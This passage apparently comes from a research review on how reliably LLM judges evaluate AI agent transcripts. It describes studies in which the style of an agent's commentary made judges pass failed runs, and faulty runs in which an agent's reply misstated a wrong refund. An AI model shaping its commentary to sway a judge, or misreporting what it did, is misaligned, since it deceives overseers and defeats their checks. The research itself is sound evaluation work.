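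Changing an attribute of the transcript is harder than adding a sentence to the judge's instructions. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that an agent's actions on a computer depend on its path through up to hundreds of steps. If a rewriter changes which button the agent clicked in step 5, the screen in step 6 should change too, and so might every later action. If the rewriter leaves the later steps alone, the transcript contradicts itself, and the judge may react to the contradiction instead of the attribute.

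One solution is to edit only the agent's commentary and leave its actions and their results unchanged. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) did this for web tasks and found that changing only the style of the commentary made judges pass failed runs more often, typically by 5 to 10 percentage points. This method isolates the effect of the commentary but can't test attributes of the actions, such as whether the agent checks its work.

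Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer support desk, changed one step of a correct run and replayed the edited list of actions, so the simulation generated the results. Each faulty run therefore had a matching clean run. For four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a judge given only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults. But it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same model received every step, with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

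Even replaying the actions didn't prevent every off-target change. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply stated the correct amount. A judge that read the whole transcript could notice this mismatch without checking the refund rules. When Mohammadi tested a real agent, its replies stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 cases, so the mismatch was an off-target change.

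The evidence on agent transcripts is still limited. The support desk follows a fixed script, and the main tests used only two language models as judges. The other two studies tested misleading notes and commentary, and none of the three trained a policy against its judges. Extending the replay method to a browser agent would require copies of websites that researchers can reset and rerun, and the agent would have to choose new actions whenever an edit changed what it saw. The two transcripts could then differ in hundreds of steps, and researchers would be comparing averages over many runs instead of counterfactual pairs.
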